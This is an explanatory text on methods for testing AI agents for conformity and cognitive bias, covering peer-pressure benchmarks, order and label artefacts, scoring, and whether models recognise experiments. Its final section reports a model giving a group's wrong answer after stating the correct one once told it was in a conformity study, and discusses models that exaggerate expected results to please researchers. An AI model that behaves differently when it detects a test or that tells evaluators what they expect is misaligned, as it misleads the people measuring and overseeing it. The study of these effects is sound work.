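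In a live discussion, the other agents write their messages during the conversation. They can give reasons, ask questions and change their minds, which is closer to how real groups work. The experimenter controls only the starting opinions and the instructions. Agents in the same discussion influence one another, so ten agents in one group do not provide ten independent results.

### When the majority is probably right

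Following a majority is often sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, and seven peers, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently choose B. The probability that B is correct is:

0.6⁷ ÷ (0.6⁷ + 0.4⁷) ≈ 0.945

An agent with no view of its own should choose B. An agent that prefers A should also choose B, even if it is right 90% of the time on such questions, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those of its peers. B still has about a 65% chance of being correct in that case. The agent should keep A only if it is right more than 94.5% of the time.

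A conformity test therefore shows a bias only if the agent has little to learn from its peers. The experimenter can use questions that the agent answers correctly almost every time on its own, or tell the agent that each peer picked an answer at random, much as Jhang told models that a random-number generator had produced an anchor.

The calculation also assumes that the peers are independent, but copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If seven copies always agree, their answer has a 60% chance of being right, the same as a single copy's.

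Even occasional dependence among peers makes a unanimous answer much less reliable. If the seven peers share a single answer on one question in ten and answer independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right only about 67% of the time. Peers who answer independently all agree on just 3% of questions, so most unanimous answers come from the questions where the peers shared one.

An agent working in a team of copies should therefore be wary when its teammates all agree. But if the prompt says only that "seven participants" chose B, the agent can reasonably assume they are independent people, and the experimenter should not count that assumption as a mistake.

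### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built the benchmark BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Some are logic problems with clear answers, and others are language questions whose answers are more debatable. Weng and colleagues tested 11 models, now several generations old, under five protocols. In all but the first, six scripted peers answer before the agent.

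| Protocol | Peers' answers in earlier rounds | Peers' answers in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No peers | No peers |
| Correct Guidance | No earlier rounds | Right |
| Wrong Guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong |
| Trust | Right | Wrong |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right |

For Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, the conformity rate is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly alone but wrongly under the protocol. Among the largest models from five families, the rate averaged 23.5% for Wrong Guidance, 31.3% for Trust and 47.2% for Doubt. GPT-4o's rates were 24.4%, 37.9% and 26.6%. Small models could conform far more often. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2-7B's rate was 95.3%, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B.

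The Doubt figure is the highest, but it doesn't measure conformity, because the peers give the right answer in the final round and an agent that gets the question wrong has disagreed with them. The agent may have discounted their answer because they were wrong in earlier rounds, or the wrong answers in its prompt may have made it less accurate.

In the Trust protocol, some conformity is reasonable because the peers answered the earlier questions correctly. The agent isn't told this, but it will notice if it can solve those questions itself.

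Wrong Guidance comes closest to Asch's design, but even its conformity rate counts any wrong answer, not only the one the peers gave, so ordinary variation between runs can inflate it. Llama 3 70B had a conformity rate of 14.7%, yet its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. If it answered 60% of the questions correctly alone, for example, losing 14.7% of those would lower its accuracy by about 9 points. It must then have gained at least 6 points on questions it had previously got wrong, and peers who gave wrong answers are unlikely to have helped. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by 14.9 points, so more of its conformity rate probably reflects the peers.

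Running the Raw protocol twice would show how many answers change without any peers. Counting only switches to the peers' answer would also help.

### Group labels and allies

Soffer and colleagues used this stricter count. They gave 12 open models questions from nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, along with wrong answers from seven scripted peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so in 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. When the prompt asked the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

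Agents conformed more to peers who shared their group label, even though the label was meaningless. In one version, the prompt assigned the agent to Group Blue and labelled every peer either Blue or Green. Conformity was 16.4% when the peers were Blue and 4.2% when they were Green. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results, so a preference for the word "blue" does not explain the gap.

People show a similar pattern, though the gap is much larger than in the models. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another group. An apparently harmless description of the peers can therefore change the conformity rate several-fold, so experimenters should keep it the same in every condition they intend to compare.

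The models' response to an ally looks much less human. Averaged over three kinds of group label, conformity to a majority from the agent's own group was 16.7%. It was 16.4% when an additional peer from that group gave the right answer, and 21.4% when the ally came from the other group. With reasoning, this increase disappeared. In BenchForm, a single dissenter also raised one of Qwen2-72B's conformity rates, from about 30% to 40%. Other experiments have found that correct allies reduce conformity, at least on visual tasks, so the effect seems to depend on the material and the models.

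### Which answers frontier models adopt

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked a few questions hundreds of times rather than many questions once.

The questions were ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model first filled each gap freely 100 times. For a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou called any word that a model wrote at least five times a preferred word. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at near, medium and far distances in meaning from its most frequent word.

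Next, the model chose between four words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants. The experimenters focused on two of the words, and the participants all picked whichever the model had chosen less often alone. The order of the options varied in the same way in every condition.

When one of the two words was the model's favourite, ten participants raised the share of the other word by:

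- 49 percentage points if it was another preferred word
- 30 points if it was a near word
- 24 points if it was a medium word
- about 0 points if it was a far word

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that all six models conform. The models did change their answers, but few of the new answers were clearly wrong. A sentence with a gap can have several good completions, and the model had already written the preferred words itself. The far words are the nearest equivalent to Asch's obviously wrong lines, and none of the 60 questions that paired a far word with the model's favourite showed a significant increase.

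That does not prove that the participants had no influence on those questions, because the same influence could shift an implausible word's share much less than a plausible word's. If a unanimous group multiplied the odds of choosing a word by 20, a word with a 30% share would rise to about 90%, but a word with a 0.1% share would rise only to about 2%.

The design also slightly exaggerates the shifts for evenly matched words. If a model has a 50% chance of choosing each of two words, one of them will usually be chosen less often in 100 trials by chance, with an average share of about 46%. The participants then endorse that word, and its share would rise by about 4 points in a new set of trials even if the model ignored them. A second set of trials with the model alone would remove this error, which is small compared with the largest shifts.

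Groups of ten participants influenced the models little more than groups of five did. For every type of question that showed a shift, the average changed by less than 3 points. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that this contradicts the intuition that bigger groups have more influence, but their experiment does not identify the cause.

Part of the explanation may be that each additional matching answer adds less information. If peers are independent and each right 60% of the time, and the prior odds are even, five unanimous answers have an 88% probability of being right, and ten have a 98% probability. On some questions, the model may also have adopted the group's word almost every time with five participants, leaving little room for a further rise. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-6 Sol, whose shift shrank between five and ten participants on all four types of question that showed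 a shift. Ten identical answers may look contrived to the model, which an experimenter could test by having one or two participants give a different word.

### The agents that agreed by themselves

In August 2026, news sites reported that AI agents conform without anybody telling them to. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, and ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, covered a paper in *Science Advances* by Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia. The paper is titled *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, according to the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

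*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment. Every agent in a group runs on the same model and starts with one of two arbitrary options, picked at random. The software then selects one agent, shows it the current choices of all the others and asks it to choose again. It repeats this until each agent has had about ten turns. The agents have no memory and never talk, so they cannot explain their choices to each other, but they can change them, unlike scripted peers.

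For most models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed this formula:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of agents who favour the first option minus the number who favour the second, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When m is 0.2, an agent chooses the first option with a probability of 50% if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

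A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above a threshold of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which works out to 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since β tends to fall as groups grow, most models have a maximum size for reliable agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried.

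The agreement was spontaneous in that nobody told the agents to agree. But the options were meaningless, so the agents had little basis for choosing except the others' choices, and following the majority could not make an agent's answer worse. The experiment therefore shows conformity but not a bias. It also has little in common with Asch's experiment, in which the volunteers could see the right answer.

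A later paper from the same group uses options about which models do have a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a term h for the model's own leaning:

P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Varying the agents' starting opinions separates the group's influence from the model's own preference, which are combined in the shifts seen in the word experiment. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever their starting opinions. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split settled on gender self-identification. But when 45 of the 50 agents started out favouring biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it.

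The paper calls the second outcome collective misalignment. Here, "misalignment" means only that the group ended up with a different answer than it would have from an even split, not that the answer was false or unsafe.

### From a tally to a round table

The format of the group's opinion can change how often an agent switches its answer. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed this in *Herd Behavior*, using GPT-4o mini and six sets of factual and opinion questions. They recorded the model's answer, told it what one or more peers thought, and measured how often it switched.

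With a single peer, the model switched its answer on 3% of questions when the peer agreed with it, which roughly indicates the background variation. It switched on 48% when the peer gave the model's second choice, and on 29% when the peer gave the answer the model considered least likely. As with the missing words, plausible alternatives influenced the model most.

Cho and colleagues conclude that agents switch most when their own confidence is low and they perceive their peers as confident. However, they measure a peer's perceived confidence as the probability the agent itself gave to the peer's answer before seeing it. The result therefore mostly means that agents switched when they had nearly chosen the other answer anyway, which is what a sensible agent would do.

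The effects of format are harder to justify. Cho and colleagues presented peers as a count, a percentage, a list of names or a series of individual statements, with or without reasons. With counts and percentages, the model switched its answer mainly when more peers disagreed with it than agreed. With names and individual statements, which contained the same information, it switched mainly when at most two peers agreed with it. It also switched more when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first.

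Adding reasons raised the switching rate on factual questions from about 21% to 30%, but reasons are evidence, so the increase is not necessarily a bias. Telling the model to "be agreeable" or "be stubborn" made almost no difference on these questions. In this experiment, the layout of the prompt had more influence than an openly leading instruction.

*The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit of social simulations, objects that a model reading a tally is not interacting with anybody and can easily recognise the classic experiment. The audit re-ran the test on 2,152 of the questions as a round-table discussion. It told the peer agents to favour a particular answer but never told GPT-4o mini the consensus, so the model had to work it out from four turns of conversation.

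The model switched less often in the discussion than with the tally. The reported odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with the tally, so if the model switched on 20% of questions with the tally, it would switch on about 14% in the discussion. The auditors conclude that the original herd behaviour was probably an artefact of the method.

That conclusion goes too far, because the discussion also made the majority much less explicit. An agent that would follow a clear majority may not have noticed that there was one, or may have been unsure how firmly its peers held their view. People also conform less when they don't know what the group thinks, and this doesn't make their conformity in other situations an artefact.

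The prompt also became longer, and the peers may have argued badly for answers they would not have chosen themselves. The agent took part in the discussion too, so it may have stated its own answer and then stuck to it, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Any of these could reduce switching even if the agent did not recognise the experiment.

The statistics do not resolve this question either. The regression formula in the paper's methods includes the agent's confidence and the perceived pressure from its peers, but it has no term for tally versus discussion, which is the difference the odds ratio is supposed to measure. It is therefore unclear what the reported odds ratio adjusts for.

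Two additional conditions would separate the discussion from the explicit majority:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit tally** | Cho and colleagues' original | Missing |
| **No tally** | Missing | The re-run |

For the missing condition with a discussion, the experimenter could add a one-sentence tally at the end, such as "Four participants favour B and none favour A". If switching returned to its original level, the clearer signal would explain the difference. If it stayed low, the discussion itself would have to explain it. For the condition with neither a discussion nor a tally, the prompt could contain a fixed set of comments, and the agent would have to infer the majority from them.

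The experimenter should also ask the agent, in separate runs, which answer most of its peers preferred. Runs in which the agent cannot tell don't show whether it would have followed the majority.

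## Collecting and scoring the answers

Many language models favour certain options regardless of the question, such as the letter B or the last item on a list. If the scripted peers in a conformity test always answer B, a preference for B can look like conformity. The answer format and the scoring rules can therefore create or hide a bias.

### Multiple choice, rating scales and free text

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios with no correct answers. Fixed options let the researchers change one feature at a time, compare repeated runs directly and score about 380,000 responses without coding them by hand.

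A fixed list can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. On arms control, where the only other options were to cooperate or not, they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

Listing the options can change the decision. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models play economic games, such as dividing money with another player. The models either named any amount or picked one of 21 listed amounts. The average decision differed significantly between the two formats in 11 of 20 comparisons. The researchers recommend open-ended answers wherever the task allows them. Open-ended answers suit anchoring tests, since a number is easy to score, but the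 disease problem needs its two options because it tests the choice between them.

Rating scales can detect a change too small to reverse a choice, but a model may favour a particular number. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) checks for this by running each item twice, once with 1 meaning "very negative" and 5 "very positive", and once with the meanings reversed. A model that always writes 4 will give a positive rating the first time and a negative one the second.

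### Five experiments on order and labels

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured how much the layout of a question affects a model's answer. In their main experiment, GPT-4 saw three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and judged which of the last two was closer to the first. Brucks and Toubia drew the sets at random, so over many questions neither position nor label should have had an advantage.

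They used 180 trios of sets and put each one into 32 prompts, covering every combination of five choices:

- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels
- which of the last two labels came first
- which of the last two sets came first
- whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

Brucks and Toubia call the fourth choice "framing", but it differs from the framing effect in the disease problem because changing "closer" to "farther" should reverse the answer.

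Overall, GPT-4 picked the first of the two options 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it picked B over C 74% of the time. Both preferences depended on the rest of the prompt:

| Prompts with | First option picked | B picked over C |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 54% | 74% |
| Symbols | 73% | – |
| "Closer" | 70% | 80% |
| "Farther" | 56% | 69% |
| No explanation | 68% | 79% |
| An explanation | 58% | 70% |

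Using symbols as labels nearly removed GPT-4's label preference (it picked % over * only 54% of the time) but made its preference for the first option much stronger. The most lopsided prompt listed the sets as A, B and C and asked whether B or C was closer to A. GPT-4 answered B 92% of the time. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model may have treated the labels as part of the sets, since B is closer to A than C is, both in the alphabet and on the page. If so, the 92% figure would not apply to questions that aren't about closeness.

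The experiment was repeated on Llama 3.1 and GPT-3. Llama 3.1 picked the first option 58% of the time, the option labelled "B" 77% of the time, and the option labelled "%" also 77% of the time. For GPT-3, the figures were 53%, 64% and 77%. Asking for an explanation weakened GPT-4's preference for the first option but strengthened GPT-3's, so a layout that works well for one model may work badly for another.

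The remaining two experiments, on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, used single words and tested a remedy. Some prompts included a statement that the experimenter had randomised the order and labels, some included a statement that the experimenter had chosen them, and some included neither. GPT-4 picked the first option 64 to 65% of the time in all three conditions. Llama 3.1 began to favour the second option when the prompt included either statement. A similar disclosure had improved Gui and Toubia's shopping experiment, where the model was drawing conclusions from the price, but a habit of picking B involves no such conclusion.

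Brucks and Toubia recommend combining the answers from all the layouts. Across the 32 prompts, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both picked each set about 50% of the time. The balanced design almost guarantees this, since a program that always picked the first option would get the same result. A separate test with single words gives better evidence for combining the answers, because doing so also brought them closer to an independent measure of similarity.

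### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

An unbalanced layout can produce a false finding about values. In the moral-dilemma study that Lin uses as an example, Kazuhiro Takemoto asked models which of two outcomes was better when a self-driving car's brakes fail, varying the number of people at risk, their age and sex, and other attributes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first reproduced the published preferences of the small model Llama 2 7B on 50,000 scenarios. When they replaced the "Case" labels with letters, the model almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, which reversed nearly all its apparent preferences.

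A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences of such models to the software that generated the scenarios. For six attributes, including number, age and sex, the software had put one side under "Case 1" about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour that side by 75% to 25%, and one that always answered "(B)" would seem to have the opposite preferences.

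With balanced scenarios, two small OLMo models picked "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time and showed almost no preference on many attributes. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, showed several preferences, but many differed substantially from the published ones.

Balancing the scenarios did not make individual answers stable. Switching to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. Some of those changes were random because the model ran at temperature 0.6. Oh and Demberg did not report how often its answers changed when they repeated the same prompt, but random variation probably changed no more than 11%, the share that changed under the mildest alteration, adding vertical bars between parts of the prompt.

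As a control, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99.7% of the time with "Case" labels and 97.7% with letters, so it understood the format. They conclude that the models are incapable of complex moral reasoning. Their results for this model also fit a weaker explanation, that labels influence the choice when the model has no strong preference.

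### Order and labels in 2026 models

The models in both papers are several generations old. Newer models still have order preferences, which tend to be small when a question has a clear answer and can be large when the model has little basis for choosing.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each of about 14,000 exam questions through all four positions. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. On a smaller set of questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with reasoning.

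In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. In a larger run, DeepSeek V4 Pro picked B 59% of the time. GPT-5.6 used all four positions almost equally, but it also picked the correct option about half the time, apparently because it could tell which one resembled real law. So its even spread doesn't show how it would choose without any information.

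Ovcharov separated a model's habit of picking certain positions from its knowledge by placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy for each position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 had a strong habit, with an accuracy of 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it also used the content.

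Sonnet 4.6 rarely picked the first option, and replacing the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or digits hardly changed this, which suggests that position mattered more than the label. Other researchers have found that the label matters more. *GYROval* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's servers.

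Most bias tests have no correct answer, so they resemble Ovcharov's hidden questions more than an exam. In Jensen and colleagues' two-option arms-control scenarios, seven of the eight models picked the second option more often than the first, by as much as 65% to 35% for Llama 4 Maverick. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the models nearly always said no, and they picked the first and second options almost equally often. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) likewise reports that reordering the options changes a model's answer more often when the model is less certain.

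A preference measured in one format may not hold in another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed answer when it restated its view in its own words, and towards the last-listed one when it answered yes or no or chose between options.

### When 70% agreement is a five-point shift

In a hypothetical conformity test, an agent must guess which of two identical boxes, A or B, contains a coin. It picks B on 65% of questions with no peers present, and on 70% when all its peers say B. Without the no-peer baseline, this would look like 70% conformity, but the peers raised the share of B answers by only five percentage points.

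Counterbalancing means rotating the order, the labels and, where there is one, the correct answer, so that a preference for a position or letter cancels out. In this test, the peers' answer needs rotating too, so they should say A in half the runs:

| | No peers | All peers say A | All peers say B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Agent picks B | 65% | 60% | 70% |

The agent now agrees with its peers on 40% of questions when they say A and 70% when they say B, an average of 55%. If it ignored them, the figures would be 35% and 65%, an average of 50%. The preference for B raises one figure as much as it lowers the other, so the five-point shift is visible in the average even without the first column.

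The baseline is still useful because peers may have more influence in one direction. If peers who said A had raised the agent's choice of A from 35% to 50%, the average shift would be ten points, and a test in which peers only said B would have missed most of the effect. A baseline also reveals an extreme habit. An agent that picks B on 99% of questions in every condition averages 50% agreement with its peers, as does an agent that has no preference and ignores them, but the first agent's habit leaves little room for peers to have any effect.

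The agent might prefer the letter B or whatever comes second. To tell which, the experimenter can list B first in half the runs without peers. If the agent still picks B 65% of the time in those runs, it prefers the letter, and if it picks B only 35% of the time, it prefers the second position. If the options differ in content, such as a red box and a blue box, the experimenter needs to swap their labels as well. Malberg and colleagues used a simpler version of this, reversing the options in a random half of their tests.

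### Reasoning, samples and token probabilities

A model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced the answer and may only be a justification for it. Li and colleagues found that reasoning before answering often reduces the effect of layout, and in Soffer and colleagues' experiment it halved conformity. But it also changes what the test measures. A company should test its agent with the same order the agent uses in practice. With some models, the tester cannot choose the order. Ovcharov, for example, could not turn off GPT-5.6's reasoning.

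Most experimenters sample an answer many times and count the results. With an open model, they can instead read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, which gives the model's exact preference in a single run. This helps with small effects such as the five-point shift in the box test, which would have a standard error of nearly five points with 200 sampled answers per condition.

Token probabilities can mislead if the reply does not start with the answer. Suppose a model is about to write "I cannot choose", so the probability of the next token is 96% for "I", 3% for "A" and 1% for "B". An experimenter who compares only the two letters will report a 75% preference for A. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model then writes, and that written answers are less sensitive to option order. Sampled answers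 are therefore safer evidence of what an agent will do.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Of 12 published experiments that Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed, only four reported the share of invalid answers. Researchers commonly discard these answers and keep running the model until they have enough valid ones. This can hide an effect, as in these invented results from 100 runs of each version of the disease problem:

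| | Sure option | Gamble | Refusal | Share choosing the sure option, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 72 | 18 | 10 | 80% |
| Loss wording | 32 | 8 | 60 | 80% |

The framing score is 0 if the experimenter discards the refusals and 40 points if the experimenter keeps them in the total. The wording clearly affected whether the agent answered, but not which option it chose when it did. If the agent had not been able to refuse, the score could have been anywhere from −20 to 50. The experimenter should report all three counts for each version.

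Discarding refusals can also remove the behaviour that researchers want to see. Oh and Demberg left out Llama 2 13B because it answered most dilemmas with "I cannot choose between the two cases", although they argue that models should ideally decline such questions.

An unreadable answer is different from a refusal, since the reply may only have been too long or in the wrong format. Jensen and colleagues counted refusals and failures separately. They read by hand the responses that their software could not interpret, which made up less than 1% of the total.

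### Human and model judges

A person or another model must judge free-text answers. A written codebook should define each category and give examples of borderline cases. The same codebook can serve as a model's prompt, which Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested in *Much Ado about Prompting* with three codebooks from experimental economics. The experimenter should hide from the judge which condition a reply came from and remove any phrases that reveal it.

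At least two people should code a sample of replies independently. Two of Jensen and colleagues' experts did this for the 40 alternatives that models had proposed under "None of the above". Both experts matched the alternative to the model's usual choice in 20 cases, and only one did in 8. They therefore agreed on 32 of the 40 (80%), a kappa of about 0.6. If experts differ this much, an experimenter cannot expect a model judge to agree with both.

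Model judges can score thousands of replies, but their reliability depends on the task. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 model judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on one benchmark and between 0.27 and 0.88 on another. The order of the replies also affects judges' choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed experiments in which models chose between two texts, and found that order decided 40% of the choices in the median run. A judge that compares two replies should therefore see them in both orders.

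A model judge can agree closely with human coders overall and still create a false effect if its few errors fall mostly in one condition. Suppose an agent truly gives the peers' answer in 50% of replies, whether or not it has seen that answer. The judge codes every reply correctly when there are no peers. When there are peers, it miscodes one in ten of the replies that reject their answer, because those replies mention it. The measured rate will be 50% without peers and 55% with them, a false five-point conformity effect, even though the judge's overall kappa with a perfect human coder is 0.95. To catch this, the experimenter should have people code a sample from each condition and compare the judge's error rates between them.

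## Checking whether the model recognises the experiment

Careful layout and reliable scoring do not help much if the model can reproduce the experiment's expected result from its training data. The disease problem, Asch's lines and the wheel of fortune appear in many textbooks and web pages, usually with their results, and language models train on such text. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data "contamination" or "data leakage".

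A model that recognises an experiment might repeat the result it has read about. It might guess what the researcher hopes to find and exaggerate it. Or it might treat the question as a well-known trap and give the answer that avoids the bias. Suppose an agent has a framing score of 20 points on the disease problem when it does not recognise the problem. With invented figures, recognition could change the score like this:

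| What the agent does when it recognises the problem | Framing score |
|---|---|
| Repeats the textbook result | 50 |
| Exaggerates the result to please the researcher | 80 |
| Gives the same answer under both wordings to avoid the trap | 0 |

These reactions can also cancel out. If the agent repeats the textbook result in 40% of runs, avoids the trap in another 40% and recognises nothing in the remaining 20%, its average score is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 24. This is close to its ordinary score of 20, even though four-fifths of the answers did not reflect its ordinary behaviour. Experimenters therefore cannot safely assume that recognition always exaggerates a bias.

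### Demand characteristics

The psychologist Martin Orne studied this problem in people and used the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let a participant guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that in Orne's 1959 work on hypnosis, the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

A demand characteristic is less direct than a leading instruction, so deleting leading instructions does not remove it. The prompt "Seven other participants chose B. What do you choose?" does not tell the agent how to behave, but anyone who has read about Asch's conformity experiments can guess its purpose.

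The comparison with people is also imperfect because Orne's participants had to work out the hypothesis during the session, whereas a model may have been trained on text that states it. A model trained to predict text could reproduce a famous result without any wish to please, because text that begins like a famous experiment usually continues with that experiment's result.

### Asking models to name the experiment

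In the PIMMUR audit's recognition probe, each of the six 2026 models read the instructions from a simulation, then an order to forget them and infer what the user had intended. The model had to say whether the instructions replicated a social experiment and name the phenomenon under study. Three models then judged whether the answer was correct.

The overall success rate was 65.2%, but it ranged from about 95% for games about dividing money to 84% for conformity, 43% for cognitive biases in social contexts and 8% for crowd movement. In an earlier pilot, models of the GPT-4o generation had succeeded in 50.8% of cases. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of 39 papers, so the newer set may have been easier to identify. Running the older models on the newer set would distinguish between the two explanations.

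The probe also reveals that there is a study, because it asks the model to name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". Some phenomena are obvious from the text alone. Even a reader who has never heard of Asch can tell that a prompt listing eight other agents' answers is about social influence. To see how often models name an experiment when there is none, the experimenter could run the probe on ordinary requests, such as a manager asking for a cost estimate and mentioning last year's figure. If the model answers "anchoring" there too, then naming the right bias in a real test is only weak evidence that it recognised the experiment.

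A model's ability to name an experiment when asked does not show that this knowledge influenced its original answers, since even a psychologist who lectures on anchoring can still be influenced by it.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, a further account of their 12 rebuilt human studies, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared recognition with behaviour in two of them. In one, people call a side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The other is the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to a second player, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return. After each run, the researchers asked the model to name the source. They also scored its agreement with people from 0 to 1, based on how likely the two sets of data were to support the same conclusion.

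| | Side effects: named the study | Side effects: agreement with people | Trust game: named the study | Trust game: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

Whether a model can name the study therefore doesn't determine whether it matches people. Rewording the materials or removing names from them lowered agreement by at most 0.052.

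Liu and colleagues add that if prior exposure still had some influence, it would make the agents look more human than they are. This assumes that a model copies the participants when it recognises a study. A model that recognises the trust game might instead play the textbook strategy for a selfish player and send nothing, which would reduce its agreement with people. Two models and two studies are too few to rule this out.

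### Telling the agent which experiment it is in

A better way to test whether knowing about an experiment changes agents' behaviour is to tell only some of them about it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* did this for several classic effects, mostly with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

In the Asch test, five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer. When the prompt described a routine group task, gpt-oss-120b never gave the peers' answer in 120 trials with the textbook lines or 120 with invented symbols. When the prompt presented the task as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, it gave their answer in 83% of trials with the lines and 39% with the symbols. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

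Naming the experiment also raised gpt-oss-120b's framing score on an invented logistics problem, from 0.02 to 0.79. On the original disease problem, the score rose to 0.62. If the model had only memorised Tversky and Kahneman's percentages, the effect should have been larger on the disease problem. The model may instead have learned a more general rule, that people in framing experiments choose differently for gains and losses. However, this comparison uses only one scenario of each kind.

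Naming the study did not always create an effect. gpt-oss-120b showed almost no sunk-cost bias (the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it), with or without the name. The scenarios stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have made the answer too obvious. In another test, the agent divided points between its own group and another. Naming the study raised refusals from 14% to 24% when the groups were based on a preference for real painters, but lowered them from 19% to 10% when a coin flip decided the groups.

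These results show that naming an experiment can produce a bias in at least one model. They are weaker evidence about tests that don't name the experiment. gpt-oss-120b was almost certainly trained on text about Asch, yet the textbook lines alone did not make it conform.

The name may also work as an instruction, because it contains the word "conformity". An experimenter could check this by inventing a psychologist and telling the agent that it is in "the Brandt conformity experiment". If the agent conforms just as often, the word is enough without knowledge of Asch.

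If naming the experiment makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret. Knowing which experiment it is in may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the experiment even when it wasn't named.

### Friends, enemies and Heider's theory

One of the PIMMUR re-runs, on balance theory, was designed to make the experiment harder to recognise. The psychologist Fritz Heider published the theory in 1946. Under it, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. Under a later version, a group of three mutual enemies is also balanced.

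In a 2024 simulation by Cisneros-Velarde, each agent received a prompt listing who had a positive or negative opinion of whom, and then had to choose whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. The auditors report that every model they probed identified the theory from this prompt.

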